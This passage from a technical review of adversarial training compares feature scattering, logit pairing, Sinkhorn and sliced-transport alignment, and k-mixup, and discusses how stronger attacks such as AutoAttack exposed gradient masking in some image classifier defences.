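2. Compute the features of all 120 images, fill in the 60 × 60 cost table and find the coupling with the Sinkhorn algorithm or IPOT.
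3. Move each perturbed image by one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient of D, and clip the result so that it stays within ε of its original.
4. Update the model so that it gives each perturbed image the label of its original.

Step 4 uses label smoothing with a parameter of 0.5. The correct class gets about half of the target probability instead of all of it, and the other nine classes share the rest.

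The coupling affects only the direction of the perturbation. Each perturbed image's budget and label still come from its own original, as in ordinary adversarial training.

Feature scattering's attack takes little compute because it uses a single step, whereas PGD training typically uses seven. If a backward pass through the network takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, seven-step training needs eight full passes per image, including the model update. Feature scattering needs about two and a third, and must also solve a small matching problem.

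### How the coupling changes a perturbation

When computing the gradient of D, we can treat the coupling as fixed. It already minimises the cost, so a tiny change in the coupling has no first-order effect on D. Only column j of the table depends on perturbed image j, which gives

∇D = Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ∇Cᵢⱼ, with gradients taken with respect to x′ⱼ

The gradient for one perturbed image is therefore a weighted sum over the clean images it is matched with. The cosine distance makes this simpler still. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the clean and perturbed features, rescaled to length 1. The cost is then 1 − aᵢ · bⱼ, and because the weights in column j add up to 1/n, the column's total cost is

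(1/n) (1 − mⱼ · bⱼ), where mⱼ = n Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ aᵢ

Here mⱼ is the weighted average of the matched clean features, and the attack turns the perturbed features away from it. Under identity matching, mⱼ is the image's own clean features. Under uniform matching, it is the average clean features of the whole batch, so the attack turns every image's features away from the same point. Under transport, it is the weighted average of the clean features that the coupling matches to the image.

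The choice can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose features have only two dimensions, so we can describe each image by an angle. Three clean images lie at 0°, 20° and 90°, and the random start puts the perturbed copy of the first image at 8°. The table shows how quickly the cost rises as the copy's angle increases.

| Matching for the perturbed image at 8° | Slope of the cost | Direction of the attack |
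|---|---|---|
| Identity: all weight on 0° | 0.139 | Towards larger angles |
| Transport that splits the weight between 0° and 20° | −0.034 | Towards smaller angles |
| Uniform: equal weight on 0°, 20° and 90° | −0.353 | Towards smaller angles |

For a small random start r, the gradient points roughly along

JᵀJ r + Jᵀ(aⱼ − mⱼ)

where J describes how the rescaled features respond to changes in the pixels. The term JᵀJ r appears under every matching. It strengthens the parts of the random start that affect the features most. The other term is zero under identity matching, because mⱼ then equals aⱼ. Under transport, it pushes the image further in the direction in which it already differs from its matched neighbours. If the image is close to another class, this may carry it over the boundary. If it is on the far side of its own class, the same push may make it easier to classify.

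When the coupling puts all its weight on the diagonal, transport and identity matching produce the same perturbation. This would usually happen with pixel distances and small budgets, by the half-gap condition. Logits are different because a good classifier gives similar logits to all images of one class, and a batch of 60 from ten equally common classes contains about six images of each.

Suppose the transport cost between a perturbed image and its own original is 0.002, the cost between it and each of the other five originals in its class is 0.012, and all other classes are far away. A Sinkhorn coupling with η = 0.01 would put only about 35% of the weight on the image's own original and 13% on each of the other five. The attack would then push the image away from something close to the average of its class. An exact solver would match each image with its own original in this example, so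 the entropic smoothing would account for the whole difference from identity matching.

### The case for ignoring labels

Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid label leaking, in which a perturbation reveals the label the attack used to create it. Suppose a one-step attack adds faint stripes to every cat image and faint spots to every dog image, because these patterns raise the loss fastest. The model can learn that stripes mean "cat" and spots mean "dog". It then does well on attacked training images, sometimes better than on clean ones, but an attack that adds other patterns still fools it.

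A model trained on one-step attacks can still fail against multi-step attacks. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained on one-step attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class. The model classified 79.86% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 0.12% under 20-step PGD. Label leaking is only one possible cause of such a collapse, but the example shows why one-step methods need testing against other attacks.

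Ignoring the label removes the most direct way for the attack to leak it. The attack can still leak some information about the label because it depends on the clean logits, and the highest logit usually identifies the correct class once the model is accurate.

Zhang and Wang also argued that label-based attacks, which push images towards the decision boundary, distort the training data by tilting and shrinking the set of images that the model learns from. They regarded label leaking as one symptom of this distortion. Feature scattering takes account of how the images in a batch lie relative to each other, and they expected it to add variety without drastically changing that structure. They offered this as an intuition and left a rigorous analysis for later work.

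The objective supports only part of this argument. Swapping the features of a cat and a dog adds nothing to the transport cost, so an attacker has to change the collection of features as a whole. This discourages pure swaps, but swaps are the kind of change that causes errors, and the objective doesn't reward keeping neighbouring images together. Using a single step weakens the effect further, because the attack computes the coupling only once, before the step, and doesn't account for whether a different coupling would cancel its gains afterwards.

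### The original comparisons

Zhang and Wang compared the three ways of matching on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Matching used in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 57.1% |
| Identity | 57.5% |
| Optimal transport | 70.5% |

They took this as evidence that good matching matters. The 13-point gap is large, and all three versions scored higher than ordinary adversarial training. For example, *Adversarial Distributional Training* measured 50.03% under 20-step PGD for a PGD-trained model on the same type of network.

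Another comparison replaced feature scattering with random noise, or with perturbations computed from the correct labels, and kept the rest of the training the same. Feature scattering gave better results than both. Two solvers, the Sinkhorn algorithm and IPOT, led to comparable robustness. Both are approximate and can leave some blur in the matching, so this comparison can't show whether the gain came from the optimal matching or from the blur.

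A reviewer suggested perturbing each image towards a randomly chosen class as another baseline. This largely avoids leaking the correct label. The resulting model reached 49.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 48.5% under an attack on the margin, the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. Feature scattering reached 66.8% and 59.0% under 500-step versions of the two attacks.

The two attacks give nearly the same result for the random-target model but differ by almost eight points for feature scattering. Zhang and Wang attributed this difference to their training attack, which takes one step and ignores labels. The difference could also mean that PGD missed some of the model's errors.

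#### Batch size

If matching across the batch helps, larger batches should help by offering more partners. Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD did rise with batch size, up to a point:

| Batch size | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 58.7 | 62.7 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 68.4 |

Zhang and Wang concluded that larger batches make feature matching easier. But going from 50 to 60 images adds only about one image per class, which seems a small change for a gain of 5.7 points, and the next 20 images bring no further gain. Batch size also affects the number of model updates per pass through the data and the noise in each update. Separating these effects from the matching would require testing the same batch sizes with identity matching, where the other images in the batch don't affect the attack.

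#### Label smoothing

The method depends heavily on label smoothing. Zhang and Wang used 0.5 without tuning it and tried other values later. They compared feature scattering with standard adversarial training against seven-step PGD:

| Smoothing | Standard PGD training (%) | Feature scattering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| 0.1 | 46.4 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| 0.5 | 46.1 | 68.4 |
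| 0.7 | 46.8 | 71.2 |
| 0.8 | 47.4 | 69.7 |

Without label smoothing, feature scattering is almost ten points worse than standard training. A smoothing of 0.5 adds 33 points to feature scattering and about one point to standard training. Zhang and Wang expected smoothing to matter. They reasoned that because feature scattering spreads images out in feature space, the labels should be spread out too, much as mixup blends both images and their labels.

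Another possibility is that smoothing makes the model harder for PGD to attack without making it more robust. The experiments so far all measure robustness with PGD or similar attacks, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Four checks for gradient masking

Reviewers raised the possibility of gradient masking, and Zhang and Wang answered with four kinds of evidence.

They first transferred attacks from other models. Perturbations made for an undefended network left their model's accuracy at about 89%, and perturbations made for a similarly trained network left it between 79.8% and 81.6%. Direct attacks lowered accuracy much further. When a model's gradients are useless to attackers, transferred attacks often work better than direct ones because they use another model's gradients.

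They then ran longer attacks. After 1,000 steps and five random starts, accuracy was still 66.4% under PGD and 58.8% under the margin attack, and results from different starts differed by at most 0.3 points. Plots of the loss also showed a steady rise to nearly the same level from 20 random starts.

Finally, they tried a greedy local search that uses no gradients. It left the accuracy at 89.9%.

These checks make some forms of masking less likely, such as gradients that are mostly random or zero. They don't rule out a gradient that consistently points the wrong way, which would misdirect an attack from every starting point, however many steps it took. The model classified 89.98% of clean images correctly, and the greedy search fooled it on almost none of them, so the search gives little evidence about whether PGD missed any.

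### What stronger attacks found

Zhang and Wang released the code and a trained CIFAR-10 model for *Feature-Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019), so other researchers could attack the model directly. Croce and Hein included it in their tests of AutoAttack. The table compares it with the model that Mądry and colleagues released. The numbers are percentages of test images still classified correctly at ε = 8/255.

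| Attack | Feature scattering | Standard PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98 | 87.14 |
| PGD with steps of ε/4 | 66.79 | 44.83 |
| PGD with steps of 2ε | 57.31 | 46.46 |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 59.12 | 53.10 |
| FAB, aimed at specific wrong classes | 38.48 | 44.75 |
| Adaptive PGD, aimed at specific wrong classes | 37.29 | 44.28 |
| AutoAttack | 36.64 | 44.04 |

Under AutoAttack, feature scattering is 7.4 points less robust than standard training. It keeps an advantage of 2.8 points on clean images.

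The pattern of results also suggests masking. PGD normally works better with small steps, as it does on the standard model. On the feature scattering model, it works much better with steps of 2ε, even though each one is long enough to cross the whole allowed range of a colour value. Croce and Hein suggest that defences with this pattern have a loss surface that misleads ordinary gradient attacks, so an attack closer to an informed random search does better. Square Attack, which is a random search, also beats small-step PGD on this model but loses to it on the standard one.

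Targeting specific classes makes the largest difference. The feature scattering model has 48.96% accuracy against adaptive PGD with the rescaling-proof loss when the attack may end in any wrong class, but 37.29% when the attack targets nine wrong classes one after another. The same change lowers the standard model's accuracy by less than two points.

Other researchers measured almost the same accuracy in different ways. In *Adversarial Distributional Training*, an attack on the model's features reduced its accuracy to 37.45%, compared with 70.85% under 20-step PGD. The model classified 37.40% of images correctly under every attack tried. The PGD-trained model on the same type of network scored 48.26% by that measure, so a difference in network size doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

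*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu) attached small classifiers to the network's intermediate layers and used them to guide the attack, leaving the original network unchanged. Accuracy was 69.01% under 100-step PGD but 35.94% under this attack, the lowest of these results.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) improved the attack's starting points in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. Their method records which changes to the logits led to successful attacks, then starts later attempts with similar changes. The complete attack reduced the released model's accuracy to 36.31%. In a separate test, better starting points alone reduced its accuracy under PGD from 52.98% to 38.08%, but changed the accuracy of three other defences by only about one point or less. The released model therefore has many errors within the perturbation budget that PGD can find from better starting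 points. For some defences, the most useful starts raised the score of the correct class, which Liu and colleagues considered a possible sign of gradient masking.

Other one-step training methods also do better than feature scattering. *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports robust accuracies of 43.21% to 44.54% under AutoAttack for four such methods on CIFAR-10. The training settings differ, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that using a single step does not fully explain why feature scattering did so poorly.

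### Why PGD missed so many errors

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer an explanation that fits both the stable PGD results and the later collapse. To fool a classifier, an attack must make some wrong class's logit higher than the correct one. It can lower the correct logit, raise a wrong one, or do both. The margin loss adds the two goals together:

margin loss = (highest wrong logit) − (correct logit)

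Gradients are imbalanced when lowering the correct logit and raising the wrong one require moving in opposite directions, and one gradient is much larger than the other. Suppose that moving right at first lowers the correct logit by 3 per unit and the wrong logit by 1. The margin, the wrong logit minus the correct one, then rises by 2 per unit, so the attack moves right. If the correct logit soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck with the image still correctly classified, even though moving left might have raised the wrong logit above the correct one. The gradient at the start was accurate, and every attempt from a nearby point would fail in the same way.

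Label smoothing makes this problem more likely because it trains the model to give all wrong classes the same probability, which can make their logits respond less to small changes in the image. The correct logit then dominates the gradient, even when causing an error requires raising one particular wrong logit.

Ma and colleagues tested this by adding smoothing of 0.5 to two kinds of training. Their margin decomposition attack starts by changing one logit at a time, then switches to the full margin loss.

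| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without smoothing | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, without smoothing | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the accuracy of adversarial training by 5.8 points under PGD but did not raise it under the stronger attack. The difference between attacks was much larger for the released feature scattering model, whose accuracy was 69.35% under PGD, 42.16% under margin decomposition and 36.25% under a set of attacks that included margin decomposition. When Ma and colleagues replaced PGD with margin decomposition, four of the 17 defences lost 20 to 30 points. The three with the largest drops all use label smoothing, and one of them is adversarial interpolation, which matches images with partners from other classes.

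Zhang and Wang's own smoothing experiment is weak evidence that smoothing mostly hid errors from PGD. Without smoothing, their method scored 35.3% under PGD, close to the roughly 36% that the model with smoothing scored under strong attacks. The evidence is weak because a stronger attack might also reduce the accuracy of the unsmoothed model.

### Does transport still beat identity matching?

There is now little doubt that the released model is much less robust than one trained with standard adversarial training. Five evaluations with different attacks put its accuracy under attack between 35.9% and 37.4%. These are upper limits, so a stronger attack could only lower them.

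Transport matching could still work better than identity matching, even if the method is less robust than standard training. But the evidence for this is the original 13-point gap under 20-step PGD, an attack that overstated the transport model's robustness by about 34 points.

PGD may have overstated the identity model's robustness by more or less than it overstated the transport model's. If the error was also 34 points, the identity model's real accuracy would be about 24% and transport would keep its lead. If the error was only 5 points, the identity model's real accuracy would be 52.5%, far ahead of transport. Some overstatement is likely for the identity model too, assuming it was trained with the same smoothing setting of 0.5, but the amount can't be calculated from that setting.

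The later evaluations don't settle this, because they tested the released transport model and did not retrain the method with identity or uniform matching. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the matching comparison under AutoAttack or a comparable attack.

The experiment would not be hard to run. It would train the same network with each of the three matchings, from several random starts, with and without label smoothing, and then attack every model with AutoAttack. It should also record how much of the coupling's weight lies off the diagonal during training. If almost none does, transport and identity matching produce nearly the same perturbations, and any large gap between the models must have another cause. If much of the weight is off the diagonal, comparing an exact solver with a blurred one would show whether the optimal matching matters or whether pushing images away from the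 average of their neighbours is enough.

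## Should clean and attacked features be aligned pair by pair or as whole distributions?

Feature scattering creates training perturbations by pushing clean and attacked features apart. Other defences first run an attack, then train the model to bring the clean and attacked features back together. Some compare each attacked image with its own original, as in identity matching, while others compare the whole clean batch with the whole attacked batch.

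### Adversarial logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model which class an attacked image belongs to, but not that the image resembles its own original more than it resembles other members of the class. To add this information, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised the difference between the two sets of logits:

J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖²

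J is the classification loss on a batch of m images and their attacked copies, f(x) is the list of logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255 and attacks of up to ten steps aimed at chosen wrong classes, the method reached a robust accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the pairing penalty.

The result didn't hold under longer attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released ImageNet model. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the attacks made the model predict the attacker's chosen wrong class. The loss surface around the images was bumpier than that of an undefended model, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but said their published figures came from other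 models, which they had not released.

The released model's classification loss covered only clean images, so it was also not the version they mainly recommended. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained several versions themselves and attacked them with many step sizes and random starts, up to 10,000 per image on MNIST. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under their strongest attack.

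| Images in the classification loss | Pairing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half attacked | No | 88.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Half clean, half attacked | Yes | 89.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Attacked only | No | 88.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Attacked only | Yes | 85.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are low because the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one. Pairing helped when half the training images were clean, but not when all of them were attacked. The 0.2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet amounts to two of the 1,000 test images.

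Kannan and colleagues also tried random matching, penalising differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images. They meant it as a control, but to their surprise it seemed to make models robust. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues measured 62.4% accuracy under a standard PGD attack and 4.1% when the attack was restarted many times, so random pairing had mostly made the model's errors harder for PGD to find.

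Random pairing can have an effect because any penalty on logit differences also encourages small logits. Halving every logit cuts the pairing penalty to a quarter without changing any of the model's decisions. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that adversarial logit pairing works partly by encouraging small logits. A lower penalty therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to treat an image and its attacked copy alike.

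### What distributional alignment leaves open

Aligning each image's clean features with its attacked features also aligns the two distributions, because the optimal transport cost can't exceed the cost of matching each image with itself. Aligning the distributions doesn't guarantee that the pairs align, because if an attack swaps the features of two images from different classes, the transport cost can still be zero.

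A classification loss on the attacked images does penalize such a swap. Suppose a model gives each image one score, positive for cats and negative for dogs. If an attack swaps the scores of a clean cat at 2 and a clean dog at −2, cross-entropy rises from 0.13 to 2.13 for each image.

A partial swap is worse, because the transport loss can then pull features in the wrong direction. Suppose the attacked cat scores −1 and the attacked dog scores 1. The matching with the lowest total transport cost pairs the attacked cat with the clean dog, at a cost of 1, instead of with its own original, at a cost of 9. Reducing the transport cost then pushes the cat's score further down, towards −2. The classification loss pushes it up, but less strongly. If the two losses have equal weight, the slope at this point is 2 for the transport loss and 0.73 for the classification loss. A pairwise penalty would pull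 the cat's score back towards 2. This problem occurs only when images cross the boundary in both directions, so it should become rarer as the model improves.

The same weakness is more severe in domain adaptation, because the new data has no labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two sets of data, one spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the other between 1 and 2. Points between −1/2 and 3/2 belong to class 1 and the rest to class 0, so one simple rule classifies everything correctly. Adding 1 to the first set and subtracting 1 from the second aligns them perfectly, since both become uniform between 0 and 1. But the two sets then have opposite labels at every location, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to 1. Adversarial training can avoid this because the developer knows the label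 of every attacked image, but only if the classification loss includes those images.

### Why the Sinkhorn divergence subtracts self-distances

The blur from entropic regularisation creates a different problem when a model trains to reduce the transport cost, because the model can lower the cost by squeezing the features together. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

S(A, B) = W(A, B) − ½ W(A, A) − ½ W(B, B)

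A and B are the clean and attacked features, and W is the lowest possible sum of the transport cost and η times a penalty for departing from uniform matching.

Take clean features at 0 and 1, squared distance as the ground cost, and η = 1.

| Attacked features | W(A, B) | S(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, unchanged | 0.38 | 0 |
| Both at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The uncorrected cost is lower when both attacked features collapse to the middle, while the divergence is lower when they stay where they were. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) proved in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* that, for common ground costs on a bounded region, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is therefore still zero if the two attacked features swap places, because the distribution stays the same.

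The divergence approaches the ordinary transport cost as η approaches zero, and a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as η grows. An MMD compares averages over the two batches instead of matching their members. With squared distance, the MMD limit is just the squared distance between the mean clean feature and the mean attacked feature. Peyré notes that the uncorrected cost instead approaches a quantity that isn't a distance as η grows.

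### Sinkhorn Adversarial Training

Bouniot and colleagues add the Sinkhorn divergence to ordinary adversarial training. For each batch, seven steps of PGD create the attacked images, and the model then trains to reduce

cross-entropy on the attacked images + S(clean outputs, attacked outputs)

The first term keeps the labels in place and the second aligns the two batches.

They measured robustness over a range of budgets, because one model may do better against small perturbations and another against large ones. Their area under the accuracy curve (AUAC) is the average robust accuracy over all budgets from zero to a chosen maximum:

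AUAC = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% without an attack to 20% at the maximum budget, the AUAC is 50%. The AUAC weights very small and large perturbations equally, so a model can score well through high accuracy on nearly clean images. It also depends on the attack used at every budget, and averaging doesn't correct for a weak attack.

On CIFAR-10, a large network trained with this method classified 49.31% of images correctly under ten-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 46.26% for ordinary adversarial training. Its AUAC up to 16/255 was also higher, at 51.93% compared with 49.37%. A competing method that aligns the means and covariances of the two batches scored 46.19%. With a small network, the method improved AUAC over ordinary adversarial training by only 0.08 points.

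On CIFAR-100, the better of the two methods depended on the attack. Under PGD, the Sinkhorn method had the highest AUAC, at 29.69%, compared with 28.59% for aligning means and covariances. Under a trust-region attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, the Sinkhorn method scored 27.80% and aligning means and covariances scored 30.15%. The large network also needed 400 passes through the data with the Sinkhorn method, compared with 200 with the others.

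The effect of η makes it unclear how much the matching itself contributes. The table shows AUAC up to 16/255 under PGD, in per cent.

| η | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-100, large network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.44 | 4.16 |
| 0.1 | 39.94 | 5.18 |
| 1 | 44.26 | 29.69 |
| 10 | 44.69 | 28.55 |
| 100 | 44.38 | 27.59 |

The sharpest matchings gave by far the worst results. This doesn't prove that exact matching is harmful, because the 50 Sinkhorn passes that Bouniot and colleagues ran may be too few at small η. With η = 100, the divergence mostly compares averages if squared distances between outputs are well below 100. It did about as well as η = 1 on CIFAR-10, although η = 1 was 2.6 points better when the range extended to 30/255. Much of the benefit may therefore come from aligning the batches' averages, with little need to match individual images.

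None of the methods in these experiments used a pairwise penalty like that of logit pairing, so the experiments can't show whether aligning distributions is better than aligning pairs.

### Sliced transport and a direct comparison

That comparison came from Le, Tariq and Woo (2023), in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*. They also proposed a method of their own, OTJR, which replaces the Sinkhorn divergence with sliced transport and adds a penalty on the model's sensitivity. For a small perturbation δ,

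f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ J(x) δ

where the Jacobian J(x) describes how much each output changes with each colour value. Alignment reduces the left side for the perturbations that the attack found. Jacobian regularisation reduces J(x) itself, without needing an attack. To save time, the usual version penalises the Jacobian in one random output direction per image. OTJR chooses the direction using transport:

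1. Match the clean and attacked outputs on random lines, 32 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100, which gives each attacked output a move along each line.
2. Add up an output's moves over all the lines to get a single direction.
3. Penalise how strongly the clean image's output responds in that direction, along with the sliced distance and the classification loss on attacked images.

Le, Tariq and Woo trained each method with the same network and attack settings and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

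| Method | What it aligns | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Nothing | 45.77 | 23.28 | 8.98 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Pairs | 46.28 | 24.57 | 6.48 |
| TRADES | Pairs | 52.06 | 27.15 | 8.28 |
| Sinkhorn Adversarial Training | Distributions | 50.73 | 24.32 | Did not converge |
| Sliced transport alone | Distributions | 51.97 | 24.35 | 8.72 |
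| OTJR | Distributions | 52.57 | 28.36 | 8.91 |

This is much stronger evidence than the original PGD tests. Sinkhorn Adversarial Training still beats ordinary adversarial training by about five points on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.52%, less than three points above the AutoAttack figure, so it shows no sign of the large overstatement that affected feature scattering. However, its CIFAR-100 model again trained for 400 passes, while the others trained for 100.

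Aligning whole distributions has no consistent advantage over aligning pairs. Sliced transport on its own ties with TRADES on CIFAR-10, is 2.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and is 0.4 points better on Tiny ImageNet. TRADES and logit pairing both align pairs, yet they differ by almost six points on CIFAR-10. TRADES compares the probabilities for clean and attacked images, while logit pairing compares the logits, and they also use different classification losses. Such details seem to matter more than whether a method aligns pairs or distributions.

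OTJR has the highest accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, but the Jacobian penalty accounts for its lead. Adding the penalty to sliced transport raises accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. Used alone with random directions, the penalty reaches only 20.54% and 8.10%. Le, Tariq and Woo compared their directions with random ones but omitted an obvious pairwise control, which would use each image's own displacement, f(x′) − f(x), as the direction. This needs no transport, and if it worked equally well, the matching would be unnecessary.

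### Closer pairs are not always better

A pairwise penalty can also damage a model. It can shrink the distance between clean and attacked features by moving either set towards the other, and moving the clean features may make them worse. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) found that a simple pairwise penalty and the classification loss pushed more than 40% of the model's parameters in opposite directions. Treating the clean features as a fixed target removed most of this conflict.

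That change didn't reliably help by itself. Many image networks rescale their activations using averages over the current batch, and clean and attacked images have different averages. Waseda and colleagues therefore kept separate averages for the two kinds of image during training. With both changes, a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 82.93% to 85.51% on clean images and from 46.50% to 49.30% under AutoAttack. A larger network's robust accuracy rose from 41.17% to 47.98%.

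The simple penalty aligned clean and attacked features more closely than any other method whose features were compared, with a cosine similarity of 0.9985. A method that aligns attacked outputs with those of a separate, normally trained network had a similarity of only 0.9236 but was more accurate both with and without an attack. Clean and attacked features can agree closely and still be poor at distinguishing classes. For example, a model that gives every image the same features aligns them perfectly, both pair by pair and as whole distributions, but can't classify anything.

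With further additions, the full version of their method correctly classified 90.89% of clean CIFAR-10 images on the larger network, compared with 84.33% for TRADES. Its robust accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.77% compared with 51.75%. Averaging the model's parameters over training raised robust accuracy to 54.03%, with 90.06% accuracy on clean images. A transport loss also moves both clean and attacked features, so the same changes might improve distributional alignment too.

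### Alignment in text classifiers

One comparison in text classification favours distributional alignment. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers to resist attacks that replace words with similar ones. It added different alignment penalties to BERT, a small language model, and tested it on film reviews. The table shows accuracy in per cent under two attacks. The training examples came from the first attack, TextFooler.

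| Penalty | TextFooler | BERTAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 32.6 |
| L2 distance | 8.0 | 26.6 |
| Covariances (CORAL) | 21.0 | 37.8 |
| Optimal transport | 28.6 | 35.6 |
| MMD | 39.0 | 44.6 |

The L2 penalty, presumably on the distance between each review's own clean and attacked features, made the model less robust. The transport penalty helped, but training was unstable and worked only for a narrow range of settings. MMD, which doesn't match examples, did best. The transport penalty was also a Sinkhorn divergence, so the result again suggests that comparing simple statistics of the batches can be enough.

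The attacks search over word substitutions without using gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain the results. But each result comes from one training run and 500 test examples, and the comparison includes only one pairwise penalty. The MMD model's classification loss covered only clean reviews, so the penalty could still align attacked reviews of one class with clean reviews of the other. Formento and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their penalties and suggest taking the classes into account in future work.

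### When there are no labels

Pairwise alignment has a clearer advantage in models that produce general-purpose features. CLIP, for example, places images and captions in a shared feature space, where users can compare them for many tasks. FARE, a 2024 method for making its image encoder robust, trains new parameters θ to reduce

maximum over δ within ε of ‖φ_θ(x + δ) − φ_original(x)‖²

FARE's target is the clean feature from the original encoder, which stays fixed. Keeping the encoder fixed prevents collapse and stops attacked features from degrading clean ones. *LORE* (2025) notes that FARE needs no labels or text, unlike two other methods for CLIP, but finds that training it with larger perturbations substantially lowers clean accuracy.

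FARE has no classification loss, so replacing its pairs with a transport distance would leave nothing to prevent images from swapping features, and even swaps within a class would matter. If photographs of a black dog and a white dog exchanged features, a dog classifier would still work, but a search for "black dog" would return the wrong picture. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) explains that the robust encoder can directly replace CLIP in other tasks because FARE preserves the original features.

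Recent papers also use "distribution" in a different sense. *RLBind* (2025), which aims to make a multimodal encoder robust, offers a choice between "point-wise" and "distribution level" alignment. The distribution here is one example's class probabilities, so both options compare each example with its own attacked copy. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used AutoAttack to compare pairwise alignment with transport between whole batches.

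## How does the choice of partner example change an attack's strength and realism?

An ordinary attack moves an image in whatever direction raises the loss fastest. Other training methods move it towards a partner, which may be another image, that image's features or a particular wrong class. Partners can be compared on three separate measures: how high a loss the perturbation reaches within its budget, how close the new example stays to real data, and whether its label still fits. A cat photograph with faint adversarial noise reaches a high loss and is still clearly a cat, but the noise would not occur in a real photograph. A half-and-half blend of a cat and a dog resembles no real photograph and has no obvious label, yet the model's loss on it may be low.

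### Three ways to match the same two batches

Suppose class A's points cluster near 0 and class B's cluster near 10. One batch contains 0, 1 and 9, and the other contains 0.5, 9.5 and 10. Mixup moves each point in the first batch part of the way to a partner in the second and mixes their labels in the same proportion. The table shows the results when each point moves halfway.

| Matching | Pairs | Midpoints | Labels |
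|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0 and 0.5, 1 and 0.5, 9 and 9.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 9.25 | A, A, B |
| Optimal transport | 0 and 0.5, 1 and 9.5, 9 and 10 | 0.25, 5.25, 9.5 | A, half A and half B, B |
| Random (one possible draw) | 0 and 9.5, 1 and 10, 9 and 0.5 | 4.75, 5.5, 4.75 | All half A and half B |

Nearest-neighbour matching never pairs examples from different clusters. Its midpoints are realistic and correctly labelled, but the model learns nothing from them about the gap between the classes. It also uses 0.5 twice and never uses 10.

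Transport has to use every point once. The first batch has two points near 0 and the second has only one, so one of the two must be paired with a point in the far cluster. The assignment with the smallest total squared distance pairs 1 with 9.5. Their midpoint, 5.25, lies in the empty gap between the clusters, where a half-and-half label is reasonable.

Of the six possible one-to-one matchings, four contain one cross-cluster match and two contain three, so a random matching contains 5/3 on average. In the draw shown, all three midpoints land in the gap, and none resembles a typical A or B.

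### k-mixup: matching two batches exactly

Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport*, turned the transport version into a training method. It draws two batches of k examples, uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total squared distance, and mixes each pair:

new input = t·xᵢ + (1 − t)·xⱼ, new label = t·yᵢ + (1 − t)·yⱼ

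The weight t is random, and the parameter α determines whether it usually falls near 1/2 or near an endpoint (0 or 1), which keeps the new example close to one partner. With k = 1, the method is ordinary mixup.

This is data augmentation rather than worst-case training. Neither the matching nor t depends on the model's loss, so the method does not search for examples that the model gets wrong.

#### Staying near the data

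The first theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface, called a manifold, inside the much larger space of possible inputs. Both partners are on the surface, so the distance from their midpoint to the surface is at most half the distance between them. Partners are closer in larger batches, so for any chosen distance from the surface and any share below 100%, a large enough k keeps that share of the mixed examples within that distance, with high probability.

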